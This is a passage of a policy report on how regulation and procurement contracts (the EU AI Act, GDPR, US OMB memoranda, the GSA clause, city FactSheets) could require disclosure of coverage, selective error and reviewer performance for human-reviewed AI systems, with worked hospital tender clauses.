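Many of these problems arose because the rule required companies to report a figure but let them decide what went into it. Apple could choose which disengagements were important, and a platform can choose whether recall includes the posts it never removed. A rule can remove much of this freedom by defining the event as something the software records automatically. A car could log every exit from autonomous mode, and a hospital's AI could log every scan it passes to staff. The company can then sort the events by cause, and a reader who disagrees with the sorting can still use the total.

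Counts are safer than percentages for a similar reason. If the template had required platforms to report how many posts they rightly removed, wrongly removed and missed, anyone could calculate precision and recall in the same way for all of them. Platforms would have to estimate the number missed from a sample, but they could publish the sample's size and how they drew it. Counts also make weak evidence easier to see. Readers are more likely to be cautious about "six disengagements in 108,300 miles" than about "18,050 miles per disengagement".

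Even with common definitions and counts, figures from different companies still won't be comparable if their systems handle different cases. California could have required every company to report city and motorway miles separately, which would have removed the largest distortion but not differences in weather, traffic or time of day. The draft rules for drug factories avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the AI with the process it replaces at the same factory. A hospital can similarly compare an AI with its own staff on its own scans. A national regulator that wants to compare products would do better to test them all on the same set of cases than to rank figures from different hospitals.

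Someone outside the reporting company also has to be able to check the result. Drug-factory inspectors can ask for test records, and the EU's rule on keeping old versions lets researchers trace corrections. Neither would reveal that a platform had mislabelled its sample. To detect that, an auditor would have to do its own random checks and blind readings, including on cases the AI had decided alone.

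## What does European law already require to be reported?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell deployers how accurate the systems are, and to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These duties don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and they don't cover most of the figures a buyer would need to judge a human-in-the-loop system. Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act doesn't require regular public reports of error rates.

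An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists product laws. An AI system counts as high-risk under this annex if it is a product regulated by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The hospital's scan reader would normally fall under Annex I as a medical device.

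### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must state the accuracy a deployer can expect, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy and its metrics, and requires accuracy that suits the system's purpose. Neither article names a metric or sets a minimum accuracy.

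If the hospital's seller declares "97.5% accuracy on the scans the system answers", it could argue that it has complied, because it has given a level of accuracy with a metric. A regulator could reply that Article 13 also requires the instructions to be "complete", and that a figure excluding the hardest fifth of the scans is incomplete unless the coverage appears beside it. The regulator's reading seems better, because the article is meant to let deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. But the wording doesn't settle which reading is correct, and a court can't do so before the article applies.

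The other figures raise similar questions:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What a regulator could read into it | What the Act doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Information that helps deployers interpret the output, where applicable | The calibration of any score that reviewers see | Calibration or ranking |
| Deferral | A description of the oversight measures | The threshold, and the coverage behind any accuracy figure | The deferral rate or selective error |
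| Errors | Accuracy and its metrics, with results for specific groups when appropriate | Separate miss and false-alarm rates where accuracy alone would mislead | The four counts, margins of error or severity |
| Reviewer performance | A system that people can oversee effectively | A test of whether reviewers notice errors | The share of errors caught, or the combined error |

### When is oversight effective?

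*Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to enable reviewers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

A provider could arguably meet each of these points without showing that reviewers catch any mistakes. Awareness in particular is a weak safeguard. Participants in the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues knew the automatic checks were limited but still missed most of the silent defects.

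A stricter reading of Article 14 would rely on the word "effectively". The article requires oversight measures to match the risk, so a regulator could accept a checklist for a system whose mistakes are easy to undo and ask for test results where a mistake could kill someone. The Act doesn't specify such a test, and a provider could fairly complain if it learned of the requirement only during an inspection.

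In a non-binding guide to Article 14, Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether reviewers notice (AESIA, 2025). For example, an AI might propose an unsuitable dose of insulin, which the doctor would have to recognise and correct. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because in live use a planted error could lead to a real mistake.

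That caution makes sense for insulin, but a result from an announced test is best treated as an upper estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. Where software can reliably remove any planted error that a reviewer misses, a test during live work would be more realistic.

AESIA also recommends recording both what the system proposed and what the person finally did. Once the deployer knows the right answers, it could use these records to count how many wrong outputs reviewers corrected and how many right ones they replaced with wrong ones. However, in the guide's list of documents, AESIA asks providers only for manuals that describe the forced-error mode. It doesn't ask anyone to report the results or set a pass mark.

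### Two reviewers for remote biometric identification

The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, for instance by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. Under Article 14, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose a system produces 1,000 matches, of which 100 are wrong. Each reviewer confirms 20% of the wrong matches and 95% of the right ones.

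| Who checks the matches | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 855 |
| Two reviewers who decide independently | 4 | 812 |
| Two reviewers, the second always copying the first | 20 | 855 |

A second reviewer can remove most of the remaining false matches, but will also reject more true ones. The benefit depends on the two reviewers judging separately, and even reviewers who never speak to each other may make the same mistake if two faces look very alike. The real result will therefore often lie between the second and third rows.

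As a simple check, the deployer could report how often the two reviewers disagree. In this example, independent reviewers would disagree on about 118 of the 1,000 matches, while a second reviewer who copied the first would never disagree. A low disagreement rate might also mean that the matches were easy, so the deployer would still need to plant some false matches to find out how many errors get through.

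The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A second check takes time that the police may not have, but a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a wrongful refusal of entry. An authority that uses this exception therefore has more reason than others to measure how often its single reviewer confirms a false match.

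### Logs and monitoring after the sale

Records kept under three other articles could supply much of the data for the missing figures. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including any data from deployers.

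At the hospital, the logs could show which scans the AI answered and which it deferred. Staff could add their final decisions and the patients' later diagnoses, and the provider could pool the results from all its customers. These data would be enough to calculate the deferral rate, the selective error and the combined error. But none of the three articles requires anyone to calculate them, and a provider could choose to monitor only how well its AI performs alone.

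Six months is also too short for errors that can take years to discover, such as missed cancers. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might later learn that a patient had cancer but be unable to tell whether the AI had cleared her scan or deferred it, unless her medical record included this.

*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft logging standard from CEN, one of the European standards bodies, would require providers to consider whether the harm a system could cause is irreversible. If it is, they would have to keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft also mentions changes in the accuracy of an AI's predictions as a kind of event that logs can record.

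### Why the duties start later than planned

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 or the list in Article 13.

The official reason for the delay is that the standards, the guidance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what a regulator would accept, and the European Union expected this to raise their costs significantly.

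Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gave companies more time without fixing this. A buyer might instead object to the extra time, because a provider that has tested its system already knows its accuracy and coverage and could disclose both without waiting for a standard.

The buyer's objection to the delay is strong for figures the provider already has. The delay is easier to defend for figures that need a common definition, because without one companies can publish incompatible percentages under the same name, as they can under the Digital Services Act. The EU could have required providers to disclose their existing test results first and to use common definitions later.

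An exception for older systems could affect buyers for longer than the delay will. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the new date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. For example, if a company sells its first scan reader in July 2028, a private clinic that buys the same model in 2032 might have no right under the Act to the accuracy information in Article 13. The exception ends if the design changes significantly, which may happen soon with AI that providers update often. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

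The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit some requirements for regulated products where another EU law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Buyers of medical devices should watch whether "equal protection" includes an equal duty to disclose accuracy, since a device could be equally safe even if its buyer received less information.

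### What the technical standards could add

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Providers can comply in other ways, but they then have to show that they meet the requirements.

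The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards bodies published the one on quality management in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

Three parts of a series called the "AI trustworthiness framework" matter most for human review:

| Part | Subject | Progress |
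|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public enquiry began on 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Public enquiry ran until 7 October 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 (planned number) | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

The oversight draft seems the most promising place for a measure of reviewer performance. The German standards body's page for the draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes a free table of contents, but the full document costs €105.20 or more. The contents list includes a clause on testing for automation bias and others on overload, overriding the system and the independence of biometric reviewers. The headings don't specify who would run the test, which errors it would use, or whether a buyer would see the result. None mentions deferral or the share of errors that reviewers catch.

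The part on accuracy could define coverage and selective error and require providers to state them together, but it may come too late for the first deadline, 2 December 2027. The logging part is due to take about a year from public enquiry to publication. On the same schedule, the accuracy part would have needed to reach public enquiry by the start of December 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows that the project began only four months before that. Providers of Annex III systems may therefore have to choose their own accuracy metrics at first.

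### "Meaningful" human involvement and the Uber cases

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives companies a reason to keep evidence of human review. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

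A company can also avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision, but a token check isn't enough. Under EU guidance quoted by Zwenneblog (2022), a decision is not solely automated if someone reviews it and takes other factors into account.

Uber raised this defence in a case about four drivers whose accounts it had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software flagged the drivers, and Uber told the court that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Its internal rules required staff to consider facts beyond the software's output. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that three of the four decisions were solely automated, because Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced them. The fourth driver had been interviewed before losing his account, which made real human involvement plausible.

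The lack of records seems to have hurt Uber's case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation. Uber also couldn't use trade secrets as grounds for withholding all information about the automated decisions from the three drivers. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, a court ordered €584,000 in penalty payments that October because Uber had not complied with the ruling.

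A company in Uber's position could keep several kinds of figures:

| Figure | What it could support | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which reviewers heard the person or checked other evidence | Reviewers used more than the software's output | The extra evidence may have had no influence |
| Decisions that reviewers changed, with reasons | Reviewers had real authority | The changes may have been wrong |
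| Staff time available per case | Whether a proper review was possible | Time alone doesn't prove attention |
| Share of planted errors caught | Reviewers can recognise a wrong output | It doesn't show what happened in a particular person's case |

If software flags 12,000 drivers a month and the risk team has 200 hours to review them, the team has an average of one minute per driver. An internal rule requiring a full investigation every time would then be poor evidence that those investigations took place.

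Meaningful human involvement under Article 22 doesn't guarantee the accuracy a buyer wants. A reviewer who interviews every driver and then judges badly is clearly involved. One who approves accurate software's decisions after a few seconds may not be, even if fewer drivers suffer a wrong decision. Evidence of meaningful involvement therefore can't replace a combined error rate. Involvement is still needed when that rate is low, because the law also protects a person's chance to have someone consider their side.

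The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to explain what involvement requires in practice. Its consultation text, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), links Article 22 of the GDPR to Article 14 of the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that, under the final guidance, reviewers should consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm doesn't use. The reviewer's screen and the time allowed for each case would both affect whether that is possible.

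In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over blocking drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, states that the decisions involved no human intervention. The events took place from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal.

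The authority found no reviewers to assess, so the fine doesn't establish how good a review must be. The 2023 judgment is more useful to a company that employs reviewers, because the outcome depended on what the company in that case could show its reviewers had done.

### Which rules could add a reporting duty?

The EU could require or encourage more of these figures without rewriting the AI Act. Four existing instruments are available:

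| Instrument | Legal force | Figures it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Clause in a harmonised standard | Voluntary, but following it brings a presumption of compliance | Definitions of coverage, selective error and tests for automation bias |
| Common specifications | Providers must follow them or justify an equivalent solution | The same, if standards don't arrive |
| European Commission guidelines | Not binding | How to read "complete" and "effectively", and what deployers should monitor |
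| Template for the provider's monitoring plan | Voluntary | Deferral rates and errors after the sale |

A clause in a standard would probably have the widest effect, because many providers will want the presumption of compliance. The accuracy part is at the earliest stage, so it should be the easiest to influence. A simple clause could require providers to report the coverage and the results on the full test set with every accuracy figure for a system that defers cases. They would need no new experiment if they had kept the answers that the AI withheld.

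Common specifications are rules that the European Commission can adopt itself under Article 41 when suitable standards are missing. The missed deadlines strengthen the case for using them, but the Commission must also consider whether a standard is likely within a reasonable time. It could prepare a short specification on accuracy now and drop it if the standard arrives. This would duplicate some work, but that seems a minor drawback compared with another delay or a first round of figures that can't be compared.

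The Commission could reach deployers more directly through its guidelines. The Omnibus extended their scope to Article 26, so the Commission could use them to explain that monitoring a system includes checking a random sample of the cases it answers alone and measuring how many planted errors reviewers catch. The guidelines aren't binding, but EU countries must now take them into account when they set their rules on penalties, so a deployer that ignored clear advice would take some risk.

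The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding monitoring template. The European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations. That flexibility is reasonable for the method of collecting data, which will differ between a hospital and a bank, but harder to justify for basic counts, such as how many cases the system answered, how many it deferred, and how many of each later proved wrong. The voluntary template could still include these counts, and a buyer could then ask any provider that left them blank to explain why.

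None of these instruments can create a duty that has no basis in the Act. The Act's requirement that oversight be "effective" gives the EU a good basis for requiring tests of reviewers where mistakes could do serious harm. A general duty on every deployer to publish its combined error would be much harder to derive from the current text and would probably need new legislation.

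## How can a public buyer obtain these figures through a contract?

A public buyer can ask for figures on coverage, selective error and reviewer performance without waiting for a new law, because a contract only needs both parties to agree. The accuracy duties in the EU's AI Act start in December 2027 at the earliest, but a hospital network that publishes a tender next month can require the same information, and more, from every bidder.

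Governments can also change their contract terms quickly. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a first draft of an AI clause in March 2026, and the final version took effect on 19 October. Such terms can affect other customers too. The US federal government is the world's largest purchaser, according to the law firm briefing Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), so its demands can influence how companies develop their products. A provider that has produced a risk-coverage curve for one customer can give it to the next with almost no extra work.

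Most buyers have much less influence than GSA. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private companies copy the structure of GSA's clause without assuming they have GSA's bargaining power. A town that needs one licence may have to accept the seller's standard terms or go without.

A hospital may also have no tender in which to request these figures if its records supplier adds an AI feature to a product the hospital already uses. Small agencies may have nobody who can design a test or interpret its results.

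Contract terms can disappear quickly, since GSA can withdraw its clause. But some have lasted. Both the Biden and Trump administrations issued a version of the minimum practices for federal AI, which Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

### What the White House memoranda require

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells US federal agencies how to use and buy AI. Its main rules on use are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train and assess its operators, provide human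 oversight, offer appeals where appropriate, and collect feedback. They must stop any use that doesn't comply.

AI can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, and OMB presumes that AI for diagnosing patients is high-impact. An agency could still argue that it bases diagnoses principally on its doctors' judgement rather than the AI's output. It would have to make this argument in writing, but it wouldn't have to show how often the doctors catch the AI's mistakes, the evidence that would make it convincing.

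M-25-21 doesn't explicitly require a measure of performance under human review, though three of its requirements could support one. Tests must reflect "expected real-world outcomes", which depend on the reviewers as well as the AI. The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. Operators must undergo periodic assessment, which could include checking whether they catch planted errors. But the agency may support the expected benefit with "qualitative analysis" instead of figures, and the oversight requirement is only that oversight be "suitable".

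An agency's chief AI officer can waive any practice if following it would increase risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. Small, temporary pilots are exempt, although agencies should still follow the practices where practicable. The exemption makes it easier to try new systems, but a pilot is also when testing how well reviewers perform costs the least.

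The rules on buying are more useful for obtaining figures. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and contracts renewed since then. Contracts must let the agency evaluate the AI regularly, for example every three or six months. The agency must use its own test data for its independent evaluations, and this data should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. The vendor must provide the access and time needed.

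These are good rules for measuring coverage and selective error, though M-25-22 mentions neither. It also doesn't cover how staff perform with the AI. Much of the protection against bad updates is optional, since OMB only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails.

M-25-22 also excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text, so agencies don't have to test minor features like spelling checkers. But a widely sold records system that summarises patients' histories might also fall outside the rules if it has substantial functions that don't use AI.

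OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), or M-26-04, applies to large language models. Agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a way to send feedback, user guides, and a model card or similar summary, which often includes benchmark scores. They may also request more, such as separate scores on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Comparing these could show whether a model is less reliable on questions where it should be less sure. But benchmark scores describe the model alone, and M-26-04 doesn't call for figures on performance under human review. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

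### What GSA's clause adds

GSA's clause applies when the government buys a language model, chatbot, AI agent or similar system and puts government data into it. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause also covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. The clause overrides conflicting terms that a user accepts by clicking "agree". It would not cover an ordinary image classifier that reads scans, although GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI in general.

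Under the clause, as described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government can run automated assessments of a model for truthfulness, safety, bias and "other factors determined by the Government", and can suspend its use at any time. The contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model give factual answers, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The contractor must also report, within seven days, any change that materially worsens the model's performance.

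An agency could choose selective error as one of the "other factors". It could also measure whether the model's uncertainty predicts its mistakes, which would turn a vague duty to acknowledge uncertainty into a test that a contractor could fail. But an automated assessment leaves out the people who check the output, so the clause doesn't require measuring performance under human review either.

| Rule | What an agency can learn about performance | Performance under human review |
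|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Results of tests and monitoring for high-impact AI | Possible to include, but not explicitly required |
| M-25-22 | Results on the agency's own hidden test data | Not mentioned |
| M-26-04 | Benchmark scores, if the vendor's documents include them | Not mentioned |
| GSA clause | Results of automated assessments, and notice of harmful changes | Not mentioned |

Public debate over the clause was mostly about other matters. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to a revised draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The contractors' association PSC (2026) warned of disproportionate compliance burdens and asked GSA to phase in the rules. ACT (2026), which represents app developers, welcomed the exclusion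 of products where a language model is only incidental.

GSA removed most of the language on ideology and relaxed some of the rules for fully open models. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, collected reactions to the revision. The Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that governments should test for bias, but worried that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The Alliance for Digital Innovation still feared that parts of the clause would keep technology companies out of the public market.

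McSherry's concern also applies to accuracy. If the government can assess a model for any factor it chooses, a contractor may not know in advance what counts as failure. Publishing the metric and the pass mark in the tender would be fairer to contractors and make the results easier to compare.

### State, local and European tools

Cities have tried to make up for weak bargaining power by asking vendors for the same things together. The GovAI Coalition began in 2023 with the City of San José, which was asking companies for more information about their products (GovAI Coalition, *Government AI Coalition*). By its own count, the coalition had more than 850 member agencies by August 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, describes the coalition's two main purchasing tools as standard contract clauses and an "AI FactSheet", a form on which vendors give technical details about their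 systems.

The City of San José publishes a template on which vendors report the system's performance metrics, its current results on them, and how the user can monitor performance. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* has the same questions, and the District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* also includes a FactSheet template, so a vendor doesn't have to start again for every customer. But the form doesn't specify which metrics to use, so the seller of the hospital's AI could write "97.5% accuracy" and leave out the coverage.

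The coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* recommends that agencies require a completed FactSheet with each bid and a new one after material updates. It adds follow-up questions, such as how accuracy varies with the data and whether a person can override the output. Its sample scoring scheme gives five points for performance if the vendor offers comprehensive metrics, clear justifications and better results than its competitors. Because this score combines the quality of the explanation with the system's performance, a well-explained system that makes many mistakes could score the same as a poorly explained one that makes few. Vendors' results are also hard to compare if each vendor has chosen its own coverage.

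Oregon's separate document for human review, *Human in the loop documentation* (State of Oregon, 2026), requires an agency to set out what people will review, who will review it and who gives final approval. A log of reviews is optional, and in many cases signing a document or closing a ticket is enough. Before releasing a low-risk output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that they accept responsibility for any mistake.

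That makes clear who is accountable, but not whether the person can find mistakes. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants who failed to fix a hidden defect were confident in their work. Oregon asks for more detailed safeguards in higher-risk uses but doesn't require a catch rate. It also accepts sampling as human review for repetitive work such as reading scanned forms. An agency that recorded the errors in a random sample could estimate the selective error at little extra cost.

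| Tool | On performance | On human review | Does it name a metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Coalition FactSheet and handbook | Metrics, current results and range of accuracy | Whether people can override outputs | Only as an example, for translation |
| Oregon's document | Reviewer confirms that the output is factually correct | Who reviews and approves what | No |
| Council on Criminal Justice guide | Accuracy, reliability and consistency | Operators must be able to override | No, the vendor proposes metrics |
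| EU model clauses | Accuracy levels and metrics, in an annex | Oversight measures, in an annex | No, the parties fill in the annex |

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide*, written for agencies such as police forces and courts, is the strongest of these on what happens after the purchase. It recommends notice of every system change, new validation after updates, and a right to refuse updates that change the risk. For riskier systems, it also recommends independent validation of the vendor's claims. But it tells agencies to have the vendor propose the metrics for success, and a vendor has an incentive to propose metrics on which its product does well.

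The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers of AI, updated in 2025, are voluntary and follow the structure of the AI Act. They have a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The annex on accuracy would be a natural place to require a risk-coverage curve, but an inexperienced buyer could instead write "95% accuracy" there without saying on which cases.

### Do vendors and agencies follow the checklists?

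Direct evidence is scarce. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on completed GovAI FactSheets and interviews about them, and finds that the forms serve conflicting purposes, including marketing. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure what share of vendors give misleading answers. A vendor completes the form while trying to win a contract, and an open question about performance lets it choose the most flattering figure.

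A buyer needs to decide before the test what result would rule a product out, because collecting better evidence isn't enough. Ontario approved all 20 of its AI scribes despite the fabricated content in their test results. The buyer also needs to check some of the answers itself, because a completed form can still be wrong.

### What to put in the tender

Suppose the hospital network from the earlier examples is public and invites bids for an AI to read its 10,000 scans a month. It should first publish that its staff alone make errors on 6% of scans and miss 22.5% of disease, and that they have 200 hours a month for deferred scans. Bidders then know what error rates they have to improve on and how many scans their systems can defer.

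The tender should also set the coverage at which the hospital will compare bids. Suppose one supplier advertises a 1.2% error rate at 60% coverage and another advertises 2.5% at 80%. If the hospital asks both for their results at 80%, the first might report 3%. Its system would then make 240 errors on the 8,000 scans it answers, compared with 200 for its competitor's, even though its advertised error rate was less than half as high.

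A supplier can't promise a combined error rate on its own, because that rate also depends on the hospital's staff. It can promise a selective error at a given coverage, while the hospital takes responsibility for measuring how well its reviewers do. The supplier's screen design also affects the reviewers' performance, so if they miss errors because the software hides the relevant image behind three menus, the supplier should have to fix it.

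### Evidence with the bid

A short clause can define what bidders must submit. A lawyer would need to adapt this one to local law:

> **Risk-coverage curve.** With its bid, the Supplier shall provide results at 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% coverage. For each level, it shall state the threshold and the number of correct detections, misses, correct clearances and false alarms, counted separately for the answers the system gives and those it withholds. All results shall come from the same version of the system and the same test scans, and the Supplier shall describe where those scans came from. The Supplier shall not change the threshold in use without the Hospital's written consent.

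The clause requires the AI's withheld answers because without them the hospital can't tell whether its staff do better on deferred scans than the AI would. The counts let the hospital compare all bidders on the same rates.

Counts of right and wrong answers reveal very little about how a model works, though suppliers may object that disclosing them would expose trade secrets. That objection has some merit for model weights and source code, and in M-26-04 OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding such sensitive technical data where practicable. GSA's June draft also exempted trade secrets from documentation duties, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes. The hospital could also obtain the counts without the supplier's documents, since M-25-21 describes how an agency can test a system by sending it cases and observing the outputs.

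A supplier might still not want competitors to see its error rates. The *AI Governance Handbook* suggests telling bidders in advance which documents the agency will publish. A hospital could publish the winning bidder's figures and keep the losing bidders' confidential, because patients have a stronger interest in the system that will read their scans.

Cost is a better objection, especially for small suppliers. A supplier that already has labelled test results can produce the curve with little extra work, because it only has to sort them by confidence and count. Collecting thousands of labelled scans, or running a trial with radiologists, could cost more than a small company expects to earn from the contract. The hospital can reduce suppliers' costs by asking for existing results with the bid and paying for the acceptance test. It could also limit the expensive tests to the one or two leading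 bidders.

### An acceptance test on the hospital's own cases

The hospital should then test the leading system on past scans with known outcomes. Suppose it selects 2,000 of these scans at random, and the AI answers 1,600 of them with 40 errors. The selective error is 2.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.8% to 3.4%. This result is reasonable evidence for a supplier's claim of 2.5% and strong evidence against a true rate of 5%.

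The same test would measure the miss rate much less precisely, because only about 100 of the answered scans would show disease. If the AI missed ten of them, the interval for its miss rate would run from 5.5% to 17.4%. The hospital could add 800 past scans that show disease. That would bring the number of answered scans with disease to about 500 and, at the same miss rate, narrow the interval to roughly 7.7% to 12.9%. The hospital should use the added scans only for the miss rate, since they would make disease look far more common than it is.

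Small agencies can share this work. If 20 small hospitals each contributed 25 answered scans that showed disease, they would have 500 together. If one hospital tested alone with 25 and found two misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 25%. Pooling could hide a problem at one site, such as an unusual scanner, so each hospital should still run a small check to detect a gross failure. The GovAI Coalition already shares forms and purchasing contracts, and sharing test results would be a sensible next step.

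None of these tests involves reviewers, so the hospital also needs a trial period with its own staff. During the trial, it should measure their errors on deferred scans and use planted errors or blind second readings to measure how many errors they catch on the rest. If they got fewer than 80% of the deferred scans right, the system would do worse than staff alone, even if the AI met every requirement in the contract. The contract should let the hospital leave in that case without paying for the remaining years.

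### Reports and audit rights

After acceptance, the supplier can report each month how many scans the system answered and deferred, along with the threshold and software version. The hospital adds staff decisions, waiting times and the results of its random checks. The supplier and hospital can combine these data into updated error rates each quarter, because monthly error rates would mostly reflect chance. A sudden change in the deferral rate, however, is worth knowing about at once.

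The contract should give the hospital access to the underlying records, including the AI's answers on scans it deferred, so that an auditor can recalculate the supplier's figures. It should also allow the hospital to share test results with other public buyers. M-25-22 requires only that contracts not stop agencies from disclosing results internally, so a contract could comply and still prevent a city from learning that the supplier's product had failed a federal test.

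### New tests after updates

GSA's seven-day notice would be too slow for the hospital. In seven days, the AI would answer about 1,870 scans. If an update doubled its selective error from 2.5% to 5%, about 47 additional patients could receive a wrong reading before the hospital heard of the change. Zava notes that GSA's clause also pairs notice of model changes with access to the successor and tests by the buyer, and this is the more useful protection. The hospital could adapt it as follows:

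> **Retesting.** The Supplier shall give the Hospital access to each new version at least 30 days before release. The Hospital shall run the old and new versions on the same scans, which the Supplier shall not see. The Supplier shall not release the new version for clinical use until the Hospital confirms that the new version's misses and false alarms at 80% coverage are within the limits in the tender. If the Supplier releases a version without this confirmation, it shall restore the previous one within 24 hours of a request. The Supplier may install an urgent security fix immediately if it informs the Hospital the same day and the Hospital can test the system afterwards.

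Testing both versions on the same scans makes the test much more sensitive to differences between them. Suppose the old version gets 140 of 2,000 scans wrong and the new one 160, counting the answers each would withhold. The 95% intervals for these error rates, 7% and 8%, overlap. But a scan-by-scan comparison might show that the new version corrects 20 of the old mistakes and makes 40 new ones. Two equally accurate versions would produce a split that uneven less than 2% of the time.

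The hospital should also recalculate the whole risk-coverage curve, because an update can change what the confidence scores mean. A threshold that used to give 80% coverage might now give 90%, and the AI would then answer 1,000 scans a month that staff used to read. The hospital should replace the test scans from time to time too, because a supplier that learns its result after each attempt can gradually adjust its system to the test, even if it never sees the scans.

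Suppliers that update their software every week could fairly object to a 30-day wait. The hospital could automate most of the test, since the scans and correct answers stay the same, and accept a shorter wait for minor changes. Skipping the test altogether would be harder to justify, because a change that seems minor to the supplier may significantly affect an unusual group of patients.

### Remedies that don't reward deferral

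A financial penalty for errors can backfire. Suppose the hospital deducts €100 for every wrong answer the AI gives. The supplier could cut coverage from 80% to 60%, as in the earlier example, which would avoid 128 AI errors a month and save it €12,800. But the hospital would pay about €16,700 for staff to read the 2,000 extra scans at €100 an hour, and 12 more patients a month would get a wrong result.

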